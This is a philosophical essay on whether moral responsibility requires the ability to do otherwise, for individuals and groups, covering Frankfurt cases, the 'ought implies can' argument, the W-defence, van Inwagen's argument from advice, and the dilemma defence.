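# Does moral responsibility require the ability to have done otherwise? Individuals and groups

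## What does the principle say, and what can "a group" mean?

According to the principle of alternative possibilities, a person "is morally responsible for what he has done ...". Being morally responsible here means being open to blame or praise. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt named the principle and gave this formulation in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), where he argued that it is false. The idea is much older. Greek, medieval and early modern philosophers mostly presupposed it, though the Stoics, Augustine, Aquinas and Hobbes dissented, and until about 1970 both sides in the dispute over free will usually took it for granted.

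The principle is about one person and what that person did. But much of what people blame one another for, such as a toxic spill or a corporate fraud, is done by many people, and in those cases it is harder to say what "could have done otherwise" means.

The principle is appealing largely because it fits the excuses we ordinarily accept. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), Kurt steals John's lunch, and normally we would blame him. But if we learn that a bully forced him to do it, and we believe Kurt when he says "I had no choice," blame no longer seems appropriate. Brainwashing would also excuse him, as would a neurological disorder that compelled him to take the food.

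The words "only if" make an alternative necessary for responsibility but leave open what else is required. Suppose Kurt took John's lunch because he reasonably mistook it for his own, and nobody forced him. He could have left it on the table, yet we would hardly blame him, because he didn't know what he was doing. So the principle implies that Kurt isn't responsible if he had no alternative, but not that he is responsible if he had one. Defenders usually intend the slightly stronger claim that lacking an alternative is part of the reason why a person isn't responsible.

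To be morally responsible, in the sense at issue, is to be a fitting target of blame or praise. This account goes back to the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, who in 1962 tied responsibility to attitudes such as resentment, indignation and forgiveness. Blaming an innocent person might be useful, say to calm a crowd, but it would not be fitting. "Responsible" can also mean having the job of putting a harm right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) separates this forward-looking responsibility from backward-looking blame for having caused the harm. For example, a government may have to repair flood damage that it did nothing to bring about. The principle concerns the backward-looking kind.

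### Acts, omissions and outcomes

Meghan puts salt in Sean's tea. She is responsible for an act, ruining the tea, and for an outcome, Sean having undrinkable tea. People can also be responsible for omissions. A lifeguard who is too indifferent to enter the water is responsible for not saving the swimmer, and so for the death.

The principle takes a slightly different form for each of these. Under it, a person is responsible for an omission only if they could have done what they failed to do, and for an outcome only if they could have prevented it. The same person can meet the condition for one thing and not for another. Bob watches from his house as a man is robbed and beaten, and decides that calling the police isn't worth the trouble. Unknown to him, every phone in the city is dead. It seems wrong to hold Bob responsible for failing to call the police, since he couldn't have called them.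 He can still be responsible for failing to try, because he could have tried.

An outcome, understood as a state of affairs, can also come about in more than one way. Sean would have had the same undrinkable tea if somebody else had salted it. Meghan controls whether *she* salts the tea, but she may not control whether it ends up salty. Likewise, a vote is the voter's own act, but the result of an election is an outcome of millions of acts, so a voter who could easily have voted differently may have had no way to change the result.

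### Earlier choices

Taken literally, the principle excuses too many people. Suppose Tom becomes violent when he drinks. By the time he punches someone, he can't control his anger and so has no alternative. We still blame him, because he drank willingly and could have stayed sober. We blame a drunk driver who can no longer brake in time for the same reason.

Some similar cases involve admirable acts. When the emperor Charles V ordered Martin Luther to recant, Luther refused and, according to tradition, said, "Here I stand. I can do no other." If he meant it, his conscience left him no alternative, yet people still praise him for refusing.

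The usual repair is to let the alternative lie in the past. In this version, which closely follows a formulation by the philosopher Alfred Mele, a person is responsible for an act only if she could have done otherwise at the time, or if the character from which she acted was partly the product of an earlier act she performed when she could have done otherwise. Philosophers call this "tracing", and the idea goes back to Aristotle. Luther meets this condition if earlier struggles and choices formed his conscience. Tom meets it too, but drunkenness is a temporary condition rather than a character, so the second clause must be read broadly enough to include both.

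The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid had a blunter reply to such cases. People said that the Roman statesman Cato was good because he could not be otherwise. Reid answered that this, taken strictly, praises Cato's constitution, which was no more Cato's work than his existence was. If Reid is right, some of what we call moral credit is closer to admiration for a person's natural makeup. That seems too harsh on Luther, and most defenders of the principle prefer the clause about earlier choices.

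The clause faces a problem, because an earlier choice seems to make a person responsible for a later act only if they had at least a rough idea of where that choice would lead. Suppose a boy copies an older friend's cruelty in order to be liked, and by forty he can't help being cruel. He had an alternative at fifteen, but he could hardly have foreseen the man he would become. Either we excuse the man, which many people will resist, or his responsibility rests on something other than that old alternative. Manuel Vargas pressed this problem in 2005, and philosophers still debate it. For this reason, philosophers who want to test the principle itself look for acts where the person is responsible directly, not through earlier choices, or not at all.

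### Determinism, and two kinds of ability

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix one possible future. If it is true, Kurt's theft followed from facts in place long before he was born, and many philosophers conclude that he could not have done otherwise. If they are right and the principle is true, determinism would mean that nobody is responsible for anything.

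Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "could" means, and it can refer to at least two kinds of ability. A general ability is a skill or capacity that a person keeps even when circumstances prevent its use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. There is a good sense in which she can still serve. A specific ability is the power to do something here and now, in one's actual circumstances. The same player has the specific ability to serve when she stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball.

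Excuses normally appeal to a lack of specific ability. A strong swimmer who is chained to the pier has the general ability to rescue someone, but he can't do it while chained, so nobody would blame him for not doing it.

Specific ability requires more than possibility. It is logically possible for a skydiver who has just jumped to float in mid-air, but she isn't able to. Whether someone has a specific ability also depends on which facts we hold fixed. Suppose a mugger says "your money or your life" to a man called Keyne, who hands over his wallet. Keyne controlled his arm and knew how to say no, so in one sense he could have refused. If we also hold fixed that he is rational and values his life far more than his cash, it seems he couldn't have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the principle finds no clear answer, and I doubt that the meaning of "could" provides one.

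One fact we might hold fixed is what other people do. In *Joint Abilities*, Maike Albertzart (2025) describes a dancer, Hanno, who can dance a pas de deux (a ballet duet) with any partner of suitable height, weight and training. He can't dance one with Jane if she has broken her leg or simply won't dance, so his specific ability to dance with her depends on both her ability and her willingness.

### Three kinds of group

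"Group" can mean several different things. In the weakest sense, a group is a plurality, meaning several people considered together who have no common procedure for making decisions. A standard example is the people who wear a path into a lawn by cutting across it. None of them planned the path, and they need not know of one another.

Two people who carry a heavy table across a room act jointly. They share a goal, and each believes that the other means to contribute and adjusts to what the other does. Theories of joint action differ over the details, but most include something like this. The carriers are a coordinated plurality, but they do not create a further agent. As Albertzart remarks, it would be odd to claim that two people out for a walk form a group agent who is also out for a walk.

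A group agent is an organisation that forms judgements and acts through its own procedure, as a university, a firm or a court does. It can continue even as its members are replaced. The philosopher Peter French separated such groups from others in the 1980s, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* recounts. He called a corporation a "conglomerate" and a crowd that gathers at a car accident an "aggregate". Philosophers still dispute whether organisations are agents in any sense that matters morally.

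The borders are not sharp. Collins, in *Precis of Group Duties*, sorts groups into combinations, such as humankind, coalitions, such as liberals, and collectives, such as a university. Her coalitions fall between the people on the lawn and the people with the table. Liberals know of one another that they hold a certain goal, and they are disposed to work together for it even when they are not doing so. Her collectives include more groups than most writers count as group agents, since a collective can last a few minutes and one member can dictate its decisions. On her account, hikers who let one of their party give the orders at a river crossing would seem to be a collective.

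These differences affect who could be to blame. If French is right, any responsibility we assign to an aggregate falls on its members as individuals. Responsibility is shared when several individuals together bear it for one outcome. Group responsibility is what a group agent itself bears, whatever its members bear. Critics such as H. D. Lewis, who in 1948 called collective responsibility "barbarous", hold that only individuals can be guilty. David Cooper argued in 1968 that claims about a club or a nation don't reduce to claims about particular people, because the same club can exist with different members. Cooper's point shows that the two kinds of claim differ in meaning, but not that a club can deserve blame.

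### Two readings of "they could have done otherwise"

Ten guests spend the night on an island after none of them takes the one free seat on the last boat. The claim "they could have left" has two readings. On what philosophers call the distributive reading, it is about each guest taken singly, and it is true because any one of them could have taken the seat. On the collective reading, it is about the guests taken together, and it is false because the boat did not have room for all ten.

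A group may also be able to do something that no member could do alone. Suppose two people walk past a heavy table that blocks a fire exit and leave it there. They could have moved it together, but neither could have moved it alone.

The same thing happens with leaving an island, even though each guest leaves for himself, whereas the pair would move the table as a unit. Suppose two people are on the island with a rowing boat that needs two rowers. They could have left together, but if each was determined to stay, neither could have left, given what the other was going to do. In the sense of bare possibility, if both can leave then each can. But a pair can have the specific ability to leave when neither member has it, because each one's ability depends on the other's willingness.

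The political philosopher G. A. Cohen applied this distinction to the Marxist claim that workers under capitalism are forced to sell their labour power. Ehring (2020) reports in *Are Workers Forced to Work?* that Cohen held the claim can be false of workers distributively but true of them collectively. Any one worker may be able to avoid selling their labour power, perhaps by starting a small business, though the class as a whole cannot.

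The principle's verdict can therefore depend on the reading. None of the ten guests can excuse themselves individually by pointing out that the boat was too small for ten, since each had a seat available. At the fire exit, each of the two people can truthfully say "I couldn't have moved it", yet the pair could have cleared the exit. Each could also have asked the other for help, which is an alternative of a kind, but asking would not by itself have cleared the exit.

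With a group agent, the subject of the sentence is singular, and neither reading quite fits. "The university could have raised casual workers' pay" ascribes an ability to one agent, which Albertzart classes as an individual ability that happens to belong to a collective. The sentence may be true even if no member could have raised anyone's pay. An informal agreement among all the members would not have been enough either, because pay changes only through the university's own procedure.

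## Why think that blame requires an alternative?

The simplest argument for the principle generalises from excuses like Kurt's. People stop blaming a shoplifter when they learn that severe kleptomania compels her to steal. A brain tumour that drove a man to crime makes us condemn him less, and so does hypnosis. We go easier on small children partly because we think they often can't resist their impulses. Praise seems to follow the same pattern, since compulsive giving doesn't earn the credit that generosity does. In premises:

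- Across these cases, we judge that someone who could not have done otherwise is not responsible.
- The best explanation is that having no alternative rules out responsibility.
- So a person is responsible only if they could have done otherwise.

The argument fails if another explanation is just as good, and there is a candidate. The kleptomaniac, the hypnotised man and the small child all lack an alternative, but they also have little or no capacity to reflect on what they are doing and act accordingly. Perhaps this incapacity excuses them, and the missing alternative only accompanies it. R. Jay Wallace developed this reply in 1994. On his view, as Paul Russell's *Deep Responsibility and “Morality”* (2024) describes it, a responsible person needs the powers to grasp moral reasons and to regulate her conduct by them, but only as general abilities. Wallace compares a professional athlete who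 drops an easy catch. It is reasonable to expect professionals to catch such balls, even on the occasion when one of them doesn't.

Some excuses don't fit Wallace's explanation. A friend who promised to meet you for lunch but is stuck in traffic through no fault of her own has an excuse, even though nothing is wrong with her powers of reasoning. But she also wants to be there, so her lateness shows no indifference to you, and that may be her whole excuse. Ordinary cases rarely separate the lack of an alternative from the lack of indifference, because most people who say "I couldn't help it" would have done better if they could. To isolate the missing alternative, we would need a competent person who willingly does wrong without knowing that he has no alternative. Frankfurt built his examples to fit that description, and ordinary excuses are a poor guide to them.

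### Fairness

A natural argument is that it is unfair to blame someone for what she could not avoid, and that nobody is a fitting target of unfair blame. If so, nobody is a fitting target of blame for what she could not avoid.

The problem is the claim about unfairness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, our sense of when blame is fair depends on the same attitudes of resentment and indignation whose conditions are in dispute. Someone who doubts that blame requires an alternative will doubt just as much that fair blame does. Wallace, for example, bases his account on the question of when it is fair to hold people responsible, and he concludes that general powers are enough. Dana Nelkin also argues from fairness, in a 2011 book, but concludes that a wrongdoer must have had the opportunity to do better. Because the two reach opposite conclusions, appealing to fairness mostly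 restates their disagreement.

### "Ought" implies "can"

A more promising argument brings in duty. Carlos Moya, in *Alternatives and Responsibility*, sets it out like this:

- A person is blameworthy for an act only if she ought not to have done it.
- She ought not to have done it only if she was able not to do it.
- So she is blameworthy for it only if she was able not to do it.

The middle line applies the maxim that "ought" implies "can", which philosophers associate with Kant. It follows that you have no duty to do what you can't do, which sounds like common sense. If you can't swim, you have no duty to jump in after a drowning man. You also have no duty to end world hunger, though you may have a duty to relieve as much of it as you can.

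Moral dilemmas seem to count against the maxim that "ought" implies "can". Jean-Paul Sartre described a young Frenchman who feels he ought to join the Resistance and ought to stay with his ill mother, and who can't do both. Moya replies that the man has two duties, each of which he can fulfil, and no duty to do both. David Widerker offered a harder case in 2005. Jones borrows a rare copy of *Principia Mathematica* and promises to return it by 10 October. On the 9th a thief takes it, through no fault of Jones's. Widerker thinks Jones still ought to return the book, and so fails in a duty he cannot fulfil. In *The W-Defense Defended* (2024), Justin Capes answers that Jones ought to return it at most in some ideal sense, and that morality no longer requires it of him once the book is gone. Capes seems right. After the theft Jones owes the lender an explanation, and perhaps a replacement.

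Some also doubt that blame implies a broken duty. Suppose a nurse injects a patient with what she takes to be poison, but it happens to be the one drug that could save him. Somebody ought to have given him that drug, yet she is plainly to blame. A defender of the argument will say that we blame her for trying to kill him, which she ought not to have done and could have avoided. This reply works only if we are precise about what a person is to blame for. David Copp built that precision into the argument in *Defending the principle of alternate possibilities* (1997). He argues that anyone who rejects the principle for blame must give up the maxim, the fine-grained view of what we blame people for, or some other assumption that looks harmless.

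Frankfurt's supporters find it obvious that the people in his examples are blameworthy. Because the maxim would help to show otherwise, they are willing to reject it. Moya concedes that this is a stalemate and tries a principle he thinks is harder to reject: someone who does everything she can reasonably do to fulfil her duties is not blameworthy for not doing more.

In his example, Robert urgently needs money for a taxi and asks his friend John. John is in a bad mood and lies that he left his wallet at home. Unknown to John, a pickpocket had taken it half an hour earlier. John isn't to blame for not giving Robert the money, just as Bob wasn't to blame for not calling the police on a dead phone. But John could have tried. If he had reached for his wallet and found it missing, he would have been blameless. If the wallet had been in his pocket, reaching for it would not have been enough to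 avoid blame.

Moya's principle is very hard to deny, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. It implies that people who do their best to fulfil their duty are not to blame. The disputed cases, however, involve people who do wrong without reluctance. Even if such a person had no better option, it is a stretch to say that he did everything he could to fulfil his duty.

### Why the argument covers blame but not praise

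The same argument, applied to praise, does not show that an alternative is required. A person is praiseworthy for an act only if she ought to have done it, and she ought to have done it only if she was able to. (The first premise is doubtful, since people earn praise for going beyond their duty.) So she is praiseworthy only if she was able to do what she did, which is true but uninteresting. A blameworthy person, by contrast, didn't do something she ought to have done, so the maxim implies that she had an ability she didn't use.

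Some philosophers conclude that the principle holds for blame but not for praise. In *Asymmetrical freedom*, Susan Wolf (1980) argued that a person who does the right thing for the right reasons has the freedom that responsibility requires even if determinism is true, but that a wrongdoer is responsible only if she could have done otherwise. In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), she derived both claims from a single requirement, the ability to act on a correct grasp of what is true and good. Someone who does the right thing for the right reasons has shown that she has this ability, but a wrongdoer hasn't, so we have to ask whether she could have done better.

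Russell compares two of Wolf's wrongdoers. JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator, has absorbed his father's values so completely that he can't tell right from wrong. Rose, a professor, watches television when she knows she should be grading papers, and nothing prevents her from grading them. Wolf holds that Rose deserves blame and JoJo doesn't. Nelkin similarly holds that responsibility depends on the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons.

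Moya arrives at the asymmetry from the way we talk about duty. We ask whether someone should have acted as she did, and usually ask whether she could have done otherwise only if the answer is no. He imagines a man who beats a weak and poor person and then says, like Luther, "I can do no other." We take these words as a mark of Luther's integrity, but coming from the attacker they suggest that something is badly wrong with him, and if we really believed them, we would wonder whether he was responsible at all.

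Erasmus Mayr gives the asymmetry another basis. Some moral norms determine which act is right, but others govern deliberation and can forbid us to treat certain acts as options. A woman who rescues a drowning child may have been unable to walk away precisely because she complied fully with such a norm. It would be absurd if she therefore deserved no praise and only a rescuer with some moral flaw could earn it.

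Reid would have said that this praises her constitution, as it did Cato's. Gary Watson, another critic, has suggested that rewarding people who could not have acted badly may be unfair to others. Russell doubts Wolf's view of blame, because Rose's lapse may also have had causes she never controlled, such as a poor moral education or lack of sleep. If JoJo's history excuses him, why doesn't hers? Wolf could accept this objection and keep the asymmetry, but fewer people would then be blameworthy. Mayr's point about the rescuer seems stronger than Reid's, at least for ordinary praise. Many recent defences of the principle concern only blame.

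### What should he have done?

In 2000 Widerker described a man, also called Jones, who decides on his own to break a promise. Unknown to Jones, a neuroscientist was ready to make him decide that way if he hadn't done so himself. Widerker asked Frankfurt what Jones should have done instead. We can't answer that he should not have decided to break the promise, because that was not in his power. In a simpler everyday case, Trent coughs loudly during Maggie's lecture because a bug has flown into his mouth. When she glares at him, he can fairly ask what she would have had him do.

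Widerker called this the W-defence, after the question's first word. Capes puts it in premises:

- A person is blameworthy for an act only if it would have been reasonable to expect her not to do it.
- It is not reasonable to expect a person not to do what she could not avoid doing.
- So a person is blameworthy for an act only if she could have avoided it.

"Reasonable" here means reasonable for a morally competent judge who knows all the relevant facts, so it does not matter that Jones had never heard of the neuroscientist.

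The claim about reasonable expectation explains more than the principle does. When Kurt honestly mistook John's lunch for his own, he could have left it alone, but nobody could reasonably have expected him to. Capes attacked this claim in 2010 but now defends it. To support the claim about what people can't avoid, he describes two people on a beach who see a child drowning. Sandy can swim out to her, but George is recovering from open-heart surgery. We expect Sandy to attempt a rescue, but not George. If George miraculously regained his strength and knew it, we would expect him to attempt one too. Only his abilities would have changed, so this case is better evidence than the earlier examples of the kleptomaniac and the child.

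Frankfurt rejected the claim about expectation. He granted that nobody could reasonably expect Jones to have decided differently, but pointed out that the neuroscientist, who makes the expectation unreasonable, had no part in leading Jones to do what he did. Michael McKenna adds that we should look at what Jones did, which was to break a promise knowingly, for selfish reasons, with nobody forcing him. McKenna admits that there is a real intuition behind Widerker's question, and thinks each side is left with an intuition it can't accommodate. Capes disagrees. Jones could not have avoided deciding to break the promise, but he could have avoided deciding *on his own* to break it, and Capes says we may blame him for that. One of the main disputes over Frankfurt cases is whether such a thin alternative is robust, in the sense of helping to explain why Jones is responsible.

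Widerker told the story of the missing book because he hoped that his argument could work without the maxim that "ought" implies "can". Capes concedes that it probably can't. If it is never reasonable to expect the impossible, then the maxim is probably true. John Martin Fischer takes this as a way to refute the W-defence by rejecting the maxim, while Capes takes it as support for the maxim. Either way, the W-defence isn't a second argument for the principle, independent of the maxim.

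### An argument from advice

Peter van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, argues from premises about fault and advice, and says that he doesn't need the principle at all. He thinks we find fault mainly over outcomes. If you promised to feed my cat and didn't, I'm less likely to say that it's your fault you broke the promise than that it's your fault the cat is dead. His argument runs:

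- If a state of affairs is someone's fault, there is something that person should have done and did not do.
- If someone who is deciding between X and Y ought to do X, then "You ought to do X" is the right answer to the question "Which ought I to do?"
- That answer is right only if the person is able to do X.
- So if something is a person's fault, that person was at some point able to act otherwise.

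His main character, Henry, has promised to feed the cat but accepts an invitation to spend a week with the president at Camp David, and the cat starves. The first premise distinguishes being at fault for something from merely causing it. If Henry had instead come home from West Africa with an unknown virus that was harmless to people but left the cat unable to digest food, he would have caused its death without being at fault.

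Van Inwagen defends the second premise, though it seems trivial, because people tell him that the "ought" of advice differs from the "ought" of moral principle. If the two differed, a newspaper's ethics columnist could be right to tell a reader to do something that a correct moral principle forbids.

To support the premise about ability, van Inwagen imagines someone who asks a friend where to take a date to dinner that night. The friend names a restaurant in Paris, which is too far away and too expensive. "I know you can't take her there," says the friend, "but that's still my advice." This is absurd, and he thinks moral advice works the same way.

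The phrase "at some point" matters in cases like this one. An ambulance driver on methamphetamine goes to 78 Downing Street instead of 778 Dowling Street, and the patient dies. The drug had left him unable to remember the right address, but we blame him as we blame the drunk driver. Van Inwagen counts this case against the principle applied to each act separately. His own conclusion requires only that the driver could have acted differently on some earlier occasion, which brings it close to the tracing version.

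Van Inwagen then adds a neurosurgeon, Nellie, who would have reversed Henry's decision if Henry had chosen to stay at home. Henry never wavers, so she does nothing. Van Inwagen holds that "You should stay at home and feed the cat" is now the wrong answer to Henry's question, because an adviser who knew about Nellie could not rightly recommend something Henry was unable to do. He concludes that it is no longer true that Henry should have stayed.

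That is a lot to accept because of a stranger who did nothing. A follower of Frankfurt may also be able to attack a premise other than the link between advice and ability, though van Inwagen claims that this is the only one open to them. Frankfurt's answer to Widerker suggests that he would deny the first premise and say that the cat's death is Henry's fault because of what Henry did and why, whether or not Henry should have done something else. Advice is also for someone whose choice is still open. Knowing about Nellie gives an adviser a reason not to say "stay", but it doesn't obviously give the cat's owner a reason to forgive Henry afterwards.

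### Alternatives that cost too much

Simon-Pierre Chevarie-Cossette's *Excuses and Alternatives* looks at ordinary excuses and asks which kinds of missing alternative excuse a person. Suppose he lives in London and is due to teach in Oxford at one o'clock, but all the trains are cancelled. He could take a taxi for £200. Instead he emails his students, takes the bus and arrives 45 minutes late. He can say he "had no choice", though strictly he could have taken the taxi. If he had been due to perform urgent surgery, it would have been reasonable to pay for the taxi. He calls an alternative *eligible* if a person could reasonably choose it given its moral or material cost.

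Suppose a bus driver loses control and can only hit a wall, injuring some passengers. This driver has the same excuse as one who could also have steered into a ravine. So, Chevarie-Cossette argues, if we have a good reason to believe that blame requires an alternative, it is that lacking an eligible alternative excuses people.

He then describes a thief who has no eligible alternative and is still to blame. The thief steals a man's wallet of his own accord, unaware that a device in his brain would have killed him at the first sign of hesitation. Nobody has to die to spare someone else the loss of a wallet, so not stealing wasn't an eligible alternative, yet the device gives him no excuse. The natural repair is to make the excuse depend on knowing, or reasonably believing, that every other option required too great a sacrifice.

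The repaired rule gives the right answer about the thief, but it no longer supports the principle, because the principle is about what a person could do, regardless of what she believed. If someone has no alternative but thinks she has several, the principle excuses her but the rule does not. Chevarie-Cossette concludes that the principle may be true but that we have no good reason to believe it.

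He also describes an unwelcome consequence of rejecting the repair. Two shop assistants, neither of whom can afford to lose her job, knowingly sell defective phones because they don't care about the customers. The first would have been fired for refusing and the second would not, but neither knows this. Without the repair, the first has an excuse and the second has none, although their motives, conduct and the consequences are the same.

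This is a strong objection to resting the principle on excuses alone. It weakens the arguments from duty and reasonable expectation less, because they do not depend on what the wrongdoer knew. Chevarie-Cossette thinks the argument from "ought" implies "can" equivocates, but in this paper he says so only in a footnote.

His treatment of excuses also has a gap. The late teacher knows about the taxi, and the bus driver presumably sees the ravine. Such cases can't show that high cost and sheer inability excuse for the same reason, because neither involves a person who is unaware of the cost or the inability. John, by contrast, had no idea that his wallet was missing, and its absence still clears him of blame for failing to give Robert the money. Perhaps a high cost excuses only people who know about it, while inability excuses people whether they know or not. But John's case is an omission, and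 a defender of the principle needs the same to hold for acts that a person does willingly.

Chevarie-Cossette leaves open one other argument for the principle. Helen Steward and Maria Alvarez hold that nothing counts as a person's action unless she could have refrained from it, so if she had no alternative, there is no act to blame her for. If the dog spilt the wine, I don't need an excuse, because the spilling was not my doing. On this view, an addict with an irresistible craving never acts when he takes the drug, which is hard to believe. And since people can also be to blame for omissions and outcomes, a claim about what counts as an action would support only part of the principle.

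## Do Frankfurt's examples refute the principle?

When we excuse people because they had no alternative, whatever removed the alternative usually also made them act. The bully who left Kurt no choice is also the reason Kurt stole the lunch. Frankfurt thought this had misled nearly everyone. Something can make an act unavoidable without helping to produce it, and he argued that in such cases the lack of an alternative is no excuse.

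### Four men called Jones

Frankfurt starts with threats. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do something. Someone then threatens him with a penalty for not doing it, one so harsh that any reasonable person would give in, and Jones does it. Whether he is responsible depends on what moved him to act, so Frankfurt distinguishes several numbered versions of Jones.

Jones1 isn't reasonable. Once he has decided to do something, he does it whatever the cost, so the threat has no effect on him. He is fully responsible, but he isn't a counterexample to the principle, because the threat didn't remove his ability to do otherwise. If he had decided on something else, he would have done that instead.

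The threat frightens Jones2 so badly that he forgets his own decision and acts from fear alone. He may be to blame for making the decision, but not for the act, because the decision played no part in causing it.

Jones3 takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it. But he had already made up his mind, and he acts on that earlier decision. Frankfurt admits that in real life it would be very hard to tell whether the threat had moved him, since a man in this position might well act from both motives. If we somehow knew it hadn't, though, we would judge him just as if we had never heard about the threat.

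Frankfurt leans towards saying that the threat did not coerce Jones3, but he thinks his argument works either way. If Jones3 was not coerced, then an irresistible threat coerces someone only when it is the reason they act. If he was coerced, then coercion excuses someone only when it is the reason they act. Either way, the plausible idea that coercion excuses doesn't support the principle, because that idea concerns why people act and the principle concerns what else they could have done.

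A defender of the principle will object that Jones3 did have an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt doesn't try to settle this objection, which also arose about Keyne and the mugger. He replaces the threat with Black, the original standby intervener. Black wants Jones4 to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones4 is about to make up his mind, and steps in only if it becomes clear that Jones4 is going to decide against his wishes. Frankfurt lets readers choose a method, such as a terrible threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct control of the brain, that would leave Jones4 no alternative on their own theory of what "could have done otherwise" means. Readers who dislike the human schemer can replace him with a machine or blind natural forces. In the end, Jones4 acts for his own reasons and does what Black wants, so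 Black does nothing.

Frankfurt argues that Jones4 is responsible because he would have done the same thing for the same reasons if Black had been absent. Black's presence explains nothing about what Jones4 did, so it shouldn't count in his favour. Frankfurt therefore proposes a different principle, that the lack of an alternative excuses people when it is the *only* reason they acted.

Frankfurt considers a version without the word "only", which excuses anyone who acted because he had no alternative. If determinism removes alternatives, that version would excuse everybody in a deterministic world. He prefers the version with "only", since a person can act both because he had no alternative and because he really wanted to, and such a person may well be responsible.

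The subtraction assumes that a fact irrelevant to explaining what someone did, and why, has no bearing on their responsibility for it. Stoody (2015) accepts and spells out this assumption in *Defending Frankfurt*. It is too strong, at least if we extend it to omissions. The dead phones played no part in Bob's decision to stay in his chair, yet because of them he isn't responsible for failing to call the police. Widerker's question about what Jones should have done instead raises a similar problem for acts. It asks what we could have demanded of Jones, and Black can change that without affecting what Jones does or why. So the general assumption isn't enough by itself to refute the principle. Much depends on whether anyone can describe a person who plainly is responsible and plainly had no alternative.

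Some philosophers object to the whole method. Robert Kane, who thinks responsibility does require alternatives, complains that the cases have become strange and esoteric, and others would limit the principle to ordinary circumstances, where nobody like Black is present. But not all the examples are far-fetched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one from Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which Sally steers to the right during a driving lesson. Her instructor has dual controls and would have turned the car to the right if she had begun to go any other way. In an example Frankfurt published in 1983, a man takes a drug for pleasure, not knowing that he is addicted and that the addiction would have driven him to take it anyway. Limiting the principle to ordinary cases also weakens it considerably, because if a strange case is even coherent, then alternatives normally accompany responsibility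 but aren't part of what it is.

### Flickers of freedom

One way to defend the principle is to argue that Jones did have an alternative. In Stoody's version of the example, Black, the founder of a league of neuroscientists, wants Congressman Jones to take a bribe and vote against a bill that would restrict research. Jones's face twitches before he decides on his own to take a bribe. Black has put a device in Jones's brain that will make him decide to take the bribe if he hasn't twitched by a certain time. Jones twitches and decides to take the bribe, so the device does nothing.

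This Jones does have alternatives of a sort. He might not have twitched. He might also not have taken the bribe *on his own*, because if the device had fired, Black would have caused the decision. Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom", and philosophers dispute whether any of them is robust.

The power not to twitch doesn't seem able to make Jones responsible, since the twitch is involuntary. Fischer asks us to imagine a story in which Jones has no alternatives at all, and then to add the power not to twitch. It is hard to see how that addition could make Jones responsible if he wasn't already. Making the sign voluntary, such as raising an arm, wouldn't help, because Black could then arrange to control the arm.

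A robust alternative must be not only under Jones's voluntary control but also one he could have chosen with some grasp of why it mattered. Suppose someone has laced his coffee with a chemical that prevents people from accepting bribes, and he never takes a sip. He could easily have drunk it, and then he wouldn't have taken the bribe. But he knew nothing about the chemical, so his not drinking the coffee has no bearing on his guilt.

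Not deciding *on his own* to take the bribe is a better candidate for the alternative open to Jones. Margery Naylor defended this proposal in 1984, and Capes also appeals to it. Kane sides with the principle but rejects this defence. He thinks that anyone who is responsible for deciding on his own to take a bribe is also responsible for deciding to take it, and Jones couldn't avoid deciding to take it. Fischer objects that if the device intervenes, Jones doesn't do anything, because the device acts through him.

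Some defenders reply that the alternative needn't be an action. It may matter because it shows that nothing determined Jones to decide as he did. But then the alternative is only a sign of freedom, and a defender of the principle needs it to matter in itself.

Michael Robinson's more promising answer is that omissions can be robust alternatives. People are responsible for omissions as well as acts, and a politician can earn credit for not taking a bribe. If Jones had held back, he would have earned credit before the device overruled him, even though holding back isn't a further action. Alvarez and Steward have defended similar views. Whether this works seems to depend on what sets off the device. If it fires because a twitch is missing, before Jones has seriously considered the bribe, he simply hasn't decided yet, which isn't a refusal and earns him no credit. If it fires only after he has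 finished deliberating and turned the money down, Robinson is right that he had an alternative that would have earned him credit. Defenders of Frankfurt therefore want Black to act early, which requires Black to have some warning of what Jones will do.

(Another reply leaves the flickers aside and says that Jones kept his general ability to refuse, which an idle device can't damage. But it is specific ability that people usually lack when they say they couldn't help it.)

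### The dilemma

Frankfurt says only that Black is an excellent judge of what people are going to do. In a footnote he adds that Jones4's face might always have twitched when he was about to choose one option and never when he was about to choose the other. In a 1985 footnote, Kane raised a problem about how such a sign could work. In the mid-1990s Kane, Widerker and Carl Ginet developed this problem into what is now the best-known objection to Frankfurt cases.

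If the twitch guarantees the decision, then the decision has a prior cause that settles it, and an incompatibilist, someone who holds that determinism rules out responsibility, has no reason to agree that Jones is responsible. If the twitch doesn't guarantee the decision, then Jones could have twitched, which would have kept Black's device idle, and still turned down the bribe. That is a robust alternative. Black could ensure the result by firing the device whether or not Jones twitches, but then the decision would be Black's.

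The dilemma doesn't help defenders of the principle who think responsibility and determinism are compatible. They have no objection to a determining sign, so Frankfurt's example works against them as it stands, unless they can find a robust flicker in it. Many incompatibilists think determinism rules out responsibility because it rules out alternatives. If that is their only reason, they are relying on the principle when they refuse to call Jones responsible, so they can't use that refusal to defend it. The dilemma works best for people with another reason to think that determinism excuses, for instance that a determined decision doesn't really originate with the person who makes it.

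Fischer's reply to the dilemma is meant to work even if the sign determines Jones's decision. Without assuming that Jones is responsible, he points out that Black removes Jones's alternatives but plays no part in what Jones does. Fischer concludes that if Jones isn't responsible, the reason must be something other than his lack of alternatives, perhaps determinism itself.

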